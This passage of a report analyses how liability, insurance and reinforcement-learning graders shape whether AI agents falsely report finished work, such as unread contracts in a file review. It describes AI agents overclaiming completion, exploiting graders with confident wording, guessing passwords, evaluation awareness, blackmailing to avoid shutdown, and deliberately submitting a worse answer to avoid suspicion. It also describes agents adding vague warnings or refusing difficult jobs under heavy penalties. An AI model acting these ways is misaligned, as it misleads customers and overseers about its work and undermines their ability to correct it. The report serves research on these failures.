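The 2.5% rate comes from the careful agent in the earlier examples, while 6% and 36% come from the customer-service and file-review tests. The highest premium is 1,440 times the lowest and exceeds the $2,000 the client pays for the whole review. An insurer that charged the middle premium of $36 would pay an average of $24 per job if its estimates were right, but $144 if p were really 36%.

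The insurer can narrow its estimate of p fairly cheaply by comparing past reports with their logs. If it checked 1,000 reports and found 60 false completions, it could be reasonably confident that the rate was between 4.5% and 7.5%. The estimate holds only while the vendor keeps the same model and does similar work.

Estimating q, the share of false completions that lead to payable claims, takes much longer. Suppose the insurer followed 1,000 false completions for a year and found that ten led to payable claims. The plausible range for q would still run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At a 6% false-completion rate, the insurer would need nearly 17,000 jobs to collect that many false completions, and the vendor might have replaced the model by the time the year of follow-up ended.

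Armilla argues that it does not need years of claims data because it can estimate the probability that a model will fail (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). Testing can supply that probability, but it cannot show how often an unread contract contains an expensive clause, or how often the customer discovers and proves what happened.

Liability insurance also costs less when false work often goes undetected. If customers prove only a quarter of the losses that false work causes, the insurer expects to pay only that quarter and charges a lower premium. Customers bear the other three quarters, which the premium doesn't reflect.

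### Whether insurers would make vendors more honest

AIUC argues for insurance on the grounds that safer agents will get better terms. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) says that the cost and availability of AIUC's cover depend directly on audit results, and that this aligns the incentives of builders, buyers and insurers.

With q at 1%, a company that insures the whole $40,000 would cut its premium by $201 per job by switching from an agent with a 36% rate to one with a 2.5% rate. But the firm carries most of that risk. A vendor that owes at most $6,000 would save about $30, or less than $8 if poor detection cut q by three quarters, and a vendor that owes nothing would save nothing. Insurance therefore encourages honesty mainly by giving the firm a reason to choose a better vendor, unless the vendor first accepts more liability.

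The premium must also depend on how often the agent's reports are false. Two agents could do equally well on hallucination and tool-call tests while one overclaims far more often. If the insurer charged both vendors the same premium, the more honest vendor would gain nothing from its honesty.

Insurance can also make vendors less careful, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. If an insurer pays every claim in full for a fixed annual premium, the vendor saves nothing by preventing a false completion until the policy comes up for renewal. Even then, some claims from that year's work will not yet have been filed.

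A deductible can restore some of the incentive. If it matched the $2,000 penalty calculated earlier, a vendor liable for $40,000 could insure the other $38,000 and still have reason to report honestly. But the vendor would bear only 5% of the loss, so the deductible would do little to make it invest in finishing more jobs. The insurer would have to encourage that investment through the premium or policy conditions.

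Conditions of coverage may well be more useful than premiums while prices remain uncertain. An insurer could refuse to cover any vendor that does not automatically compare its agents' reports with logs. It could also require the vendor to test for overclaims and disclose the results, so that the vendor could not protect itself by avoiding the evidence. AIUC already requires testing, but it also writes the standard and accredits the auditors. Lenient audits could win AIUC more customers, although the insurers behind its policies would then face more claims.

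No published evidence yet shows that AI insurance has changed how often agents make false reports. Its benefit for customers of small vendors is clearer, because an insured vendor with $10,000 in assets could pay a $40,000 judgment. Such vendors may not buy insurance voluntarily, since they have little to lose. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends making insurance compulsory for certain uses of AI.

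### One fault and thousands of claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 review firms each have an independent 1% chance of a $40,000 loss in a year. The insurer expects 100 claims, or $4 million. With a 50% loading, it collects $6 million in premiums, and the claims will almost never exceed that.

Suppose the firms all use agents built on the same model, and an update makes those agents skip files. If one firm in five suffers a loss, the insurer faces 2,000 claims worth $80 million, which is more than 13 years of premiums. Munich Re's *aiSure* page warns that AI systems repeat their mistakes until someone finds and corrects them, so the number of claims could keep growing.

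Leung and colleagues regard this dependence on a few models as the only new problem in insuring AI. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who argues that insurers could absorb one very large loss but cannot easily price a model provider's mistake that affects many customers at once. They found no public product designed to cover losses that build up across many insurers. Armilla's $5 million limit per model caps each policyholder's claims, but thousands of policyholders could still claim for the same fault.

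GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC-led study behind the 90% estimate, is more optimistic. It argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards and models of large-scale losses.

False completions also give insurers time to act, which a sudden cyberattack does not. If the contracts' notice deadlines fall evenly through the year and the first missed renewal is discovered on day 60, about five-sixths of the deadlines are still ahead. The insurer could warn all 10,000 firms to check their logs and read the skipped contracts. At $650 per firm, this would cost $6.5 million and could prevent about $67 million of the $80 million in losses. However, the insurer would need to recognise the first claim as a fault in the model, and a firm that feared a higher premium might delay reporting it.

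## How liability reaches the training of agents

An insurer could compensate all 10,000 of those firms without changing the model that skipped their contracts. Only the developer can change the model, by rewarding different behavior in training. A claim has to pass through several companies before the developer has any reason to do so.

### From a paid claim to a changed model

Once a claim in the worked example reached the vendor, the vendor could complain to the developer or threaten to switch models. If the developer took this seriously, its engineers would write training tasks that reward true reports, and a later model might report more honestly on similar jobs.

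The money runs out before it reaches the developer. Suppose 100 clients, each with a different firm, lose $40,000 to a missed clause, and a quarter of them can prove why. The firms owe their clients the full loss, and the vendors have promised true reports under a $6,000 cap:

| Party | Loses or pays | Recovers | Bears in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | $4,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
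| Firms | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $850,000 |
| Vendors | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Developer | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Vendors with a broad disclaimer would pay nothing either. The developer might still lose a customer, such as the vendor described earlier, which has 100 client firms and spends $48,000 a year on its model. But the vendor would need a better model to switch to, and in the tests by Smyth and colleagues, even the best of the 12 models gave a misleading report in 59% of its incomplete reviews.

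The vendor cannot retrain the model, but it can change the agent's instructions or block reports that don't match the log. This may solve the problem for its own customers. The vendor then has less reason to complain to the developer, who may never learn that the model overstates its work on long reviews.

Claims also arrive late. If an agent had skipped the clause on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5, the client would have found out on 8 August. Anthropic published the card for the next version, Fable 5.1, 24 days later. The developer might have replaced the model twice before lawyers settled who owed what.

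A refund doesn't change the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so the agent starts its next job no different from before. A single claim is also only one example, and training needs many. A claim is mainly useful for showing the developer what kind of training task to build, such as a review of 400 documents with a log of which ones the agent opened. To build the task well, the developer would want the original log, which may contain contracts that the client does not want to share.

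Liability reaches training much more directly when the developer sells the agent itself. The developer then stands to lose the $500 fee instead of $40, and the complaint goes to the company that trains the model. The outcome-based fees that OpenAI has reportedly offered would have this effect, although the developer would still need a reliable way to tell which reports were false.

### Why training can reward a false report

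Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a *grader* (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader gives credit for saying the job is done, training rewards the model for saying so whether or not it is true.

Suppose a full review scores 1 point and a report that the grader recognises as false scores 0. An agent that opens 270 of 400 contracts and says so could receive partial credit of 0.675 points. A false claim to have read all 400 would score as follows:

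| How the grader checks | False reports caught | Average score for a false report | Honest report scores higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the report | 0% | 1.00 | No |
| Uses an AI judge like the best in Advani's test | 13% | 0.87 | No |
| Compares claims with the log, as FaithDetector does | 87% | 0.13 | Yes, with partial credit |
| Counts the opened files exactly | 100% | 0 | Yes, with partial credit |

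The catch rates come from different tests, so the scores are only illustrative. Without partial credit, the honest report scores 0 and never scores higher than the false one, even when the grader catches every false report. To make the honest report score higher, the developer must either reward admissions or give false reports a score below zero.

Advani found that AI judges rated jobs 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent used confident words such as "successfully", regardless of what it had done. When agents left no closing message, the judges treated long sequences of actions as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up. Training an agent on such a judge's ratings could teach it to sound confident or take unnecessary actions.

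Checking the final result is safer but still misses some dishonesty. Cao and colleagues, whose work Advani cites, examined runs that a customer-service test had scored as successes. Between 27% and 78% of those runs broke the required procedure, for example by skipping a policy check or inventing a communication. A grader that checked only the outcome would have given full reward to the runs that broke procedure.

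In Qwen-AgentWorld, Yang and colleagues trained a model to simulate an agent's tools by predicting what each tool would return. The model learned to exploit the judge that scored its predictions by inserting assurances of success or repeating the judge's criteria, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. An agent that later practised in this kind of simulator might see "success" after actions that would have failed with real tools.

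An earlier system, SALMON, learned to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, so its developers added a rule against judging its own performance. Better judges can resist crude flattery. Yang and colleagues cite another test in which fixed persuasive text with no information about the task won under 1% of comparisons, though more structured attacks did better.

Large developers also accidentally reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes training tasks that began at a login screen but supplied no password. Some runs scored well because the model guessed common passwords such as "admin123". An agent that stopped and reported the missing password would presumably have scored worse.

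The habit also appeared in a follow-up test on tasks where training had not shown this problem, with every Claude model trying to guess the password in every run. Anthropic then audited its computer-use tasks and found that about half either rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible. It had missed the problem because it had tested the tasks on older models that could not find the shortcuts, and had not rechecked old tasks after improving its tests. It has removed the affected tasks from future training until it can fix them.

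### Models that aim at the grader

A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents to give them different beliefs about what their grader and OpenAI's leadership preferred. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

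The researchers used two *checkpoints*, saved copies from different stages of training, of OpenAI's o3 model:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents, which suggests that it already behaved as if completion was what counted. In 14 coding tests, the model also became more sensitive during training to the grader's style preferences, such as the type of quotation mark. Its sensitivity to other authorities' preferences changed little.

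In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Teaching a model to cheat in one setting therefore seems to make its behaviour depend more on graders' preferences in general.

These results do not show how released products behave, because the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training and the documents were written to give them false beliefs. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

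For liability, the 9% matters as much as the 87%. A developer that rewarded honesty in training might get much more of it, even from a reward-seeking model. But that model's honesty could depend on whether it predicts that a grader will check. If customers' claims led the developer to penalise false reports only on tasks with good logs, the model might learn to avoid false reports only where logs are kept.

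### What developers measure

Developers publish test results for new models in *system cards*. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. Both companies therefore track the problem, whatever their contracts say about accuracy.

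Reported rates of models misrepresenting their work have fallen. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which models had to summarise a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. The rate of dishonest summaries was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports in its September card that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

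But Fable 5, which had a 4.6% rate on the summary test, falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs on OverclaimBench. The difference may arise because the model can see the failed tests in the summary test, while in a file review it has to notice what is missing from its own work. A vendor that chose Fable 5 for contract review because of the 4.6% figure could have badly underestimated the risk of false claims.

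Anthropic's employees have had similar trouble with the related Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the June card, describes a review of 886 sessions of real internal work. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

Anthropic also measures how often training rewards a model for cheating, defined here as taking answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On a large group of coding tasks, this happened in about 0.06% of training attempts for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for the earlier models tested. Models tried to cheat far more often than they were rewarded for it. Even at 0.06%, a million training attempts would include about 600 in which cheating was rewarded.

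Another model did the scoring, so some of these cases may be wrong. The tested model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to an actual choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this made the model look better or worse.

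### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to reward honesty separately from success. Its paper *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession* after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the main answer's score.

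A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for the task and earn more by confessing. OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line that also lets informants keep the proceeds of their own wrongdoing. In the worked example, the agent would still be rewarded if its grader accepted that it had read 400 contracts, and it would earn an additional reward for confessing that it had opened only 270.

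In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This average counts all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If it had broken instructions in half of them, for example, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

OpenAI also trained both the main answers and the confessions using a weak judge that the model could fool. The main answers became less accurate as the model learned to exploit the judge, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI attributes this to the truth being easier to tell than a made-up story that would pass.

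That may not remain true. "I found no problems" is easy to say, and checking it can be as hard as checking the original work. A more capable model might also predict better which lies would go undetected. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept, trained on a small scale. It says that most missed violations came from genuine confusion, and an agent cannot confess to skipping 130 files if it does not realise it skipped them.

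Confessions also leave the original false report in place. They help a customer only if the vendor asks the agent for one and passes it on, and a vendor that owes a refund for each false report may prefer not to ask. A contract could require the vendor to deliver a confession with every report, and have it owe less for a gap it discloses than for one the customer discovers.

The developer should be careful about using refunds as a training signal. If the developer lowered the model's reward whenever a confession led to a refund, the model would have a reason to stop confessing. The developer could instead penalise false statements in the main report, using the log as evidence, and leave the confession's reward unchanged.

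### How far better behaviour carries over

A developer cannot train an agent on every job customers might give it, so the developer needs the agent's honesty about one kind of work to carry over to others.

The clearest evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different problem, how to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, and adding the ethical reasoning behind those responses reduced it to 3%.

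The researchers also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. About 3 million *tokens* (pieces of text, often parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and Clauday reports that the effect generalised better. skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why* quotes Anthropic's claim that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in the test, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

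If honest reporting works the same way, a developer might do better to teach a model why a customer needs to know about unread files than to train it on thousands of file reviews. That is a big assumption, because blackmail is dramatic enough for a model to recognise as wrong, whereas an agent may write "all 400 read" without checking. Claude models had already stopped blackmailing in the test when Smyth and colleagues found them overclaiming.

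### What each arrangement would reward

Suppose a developer took a vendor's payments under each arrangement and used them directly as the training reward. No developer is known to do this, but the exercise shows which behaviour each arrangement favours:

| Arrangement | What saves the vendor money | Behaviour that training would reward |
|---|---|---|
| Broad disclaimer | Nothing | No change |
| Damages for the customer's full loss | Fewer losses that customers can prove | Fewer failures, and true reports where customers can check |
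| Warranty to redo faulty work | Fewer complaints in time | Fewer detected failures |
| Report warranty with a log | Fewer mismatches between report and log | True reports, or vague ones |
| 14-day escrow | No complaint for 14 days | Work that looks finished for 14 days |
| Outcome-based fee with an AI judge | More verdicts of success | Confident closing messages |
| Full refund on discovery | Fewer discoveries | Fewer detected failures |
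| Insurance with an accuracy target | A higher average score | Fewer failures overall, with little effect on reports |

Halving the chance that a false report is detected cuts a vendor's expected bill as much as halving the number of false reports. Logging less of an agent's work may be much cheaper than training a more honest agent, so the draft warranty treats a missing log entry as work not done.

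Training can also produce an agent whose work looks complete even in a good log. An agent that loses points for every unopened file may learn to read one line of each. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from another Anthropic card in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A grader should therefore look at how much of each file the agent read, and the developer should sometimes check using methods the model has not seen.

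Heavy penalties for false statements can also train an agent to add the same vague warning to every report. Anthropic reports much less hallucination and sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its predecessor, but mentions "wet blanket" responses as an exception. To discourage vague warnings, a grader could compare the agent's list of unread files with the log and deduct points for each unread file it omits and each opened file it includes. An agent that listed all 400 contracts as possibly unread would then lose points for the 270 it had opened, even though it correctly included the 130 it had not.

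The same penalties can make agents turn down difficult work. Suppose a finished job earns 1 point, a false report loses 4 and a refusal earns 0. The agent does better to refuse any job on which it has more than a 20% chance of reporting falsely. A refusal is much better for the client than a false completion, but a vendor cannot sell an agent that refuses every long review. Partial credit helps with this too, since an agent that reads 270 contracts and says so earns 0.675 points instead of none.

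### Whether other pressures matter more

There is little direct evidence that a customer's claim has changed how a developer trains its models. The changes described above had other origins. Anthropic removed its faulty computer-use tasks after its own monitoring revealed the problem, and OpenAI presents confessions as safety research. Both companies might also have had customers' complaints in mind, but neither mentions any in its published explanation.

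Developers' own use of agents may influence training more than liability does. When an agent falsely reports to an Anthropic engineer that its code works, Anthropic loses the engineer's time, and no contract or liability cap limits that loss. Its engineers can also read the logs and change the training. This pressure is strongest for software and does little for contract review, where Anthropic does not bear its customers' losses.

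Public comparisons can affect many sales at once. Suppose a developer earns $48,000 a year from each of 1,000 vendors. If a poor result on a test such as OverclaimBench drove away 1% of them, the developer would lose $480,000 a year, ten times the loss from one dissatisfied vendor leaving. But developers may respond by training for the published test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples resembling the test was the less efficient way to improve behaviour.

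Regulation has so far focused on systemic risks, which do not include losses such as a missed renewal clause. Anthropic describes its framework for complying with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice as a way to manage systemic risks. Ordinary customers may still benefit, because the card in which Anthropic assesses its models' risks also covers false claims that work is complete.

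Vendors can run their own tests using old jobs and their logs. About 25 jobs on each model would usually be enough to distinguish a 36% rate of false completion from a 2.5% rate. Distinguishing 4.6% from 3.7% would take about 7,700 jobs on each, which is more than six years' work for the vendor in the example. Buyers can therefore reject a model that often reports false completions, but they will hardly notice further improvements once the rate is low.

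Liability gives vendors a reason to run these tests and pay for the results. Under the $2,000 report warranty described earlier, for example, the vendor could afford to pay several times its current $40 for the careful agent's model, unless its own log check already caught the false reports.
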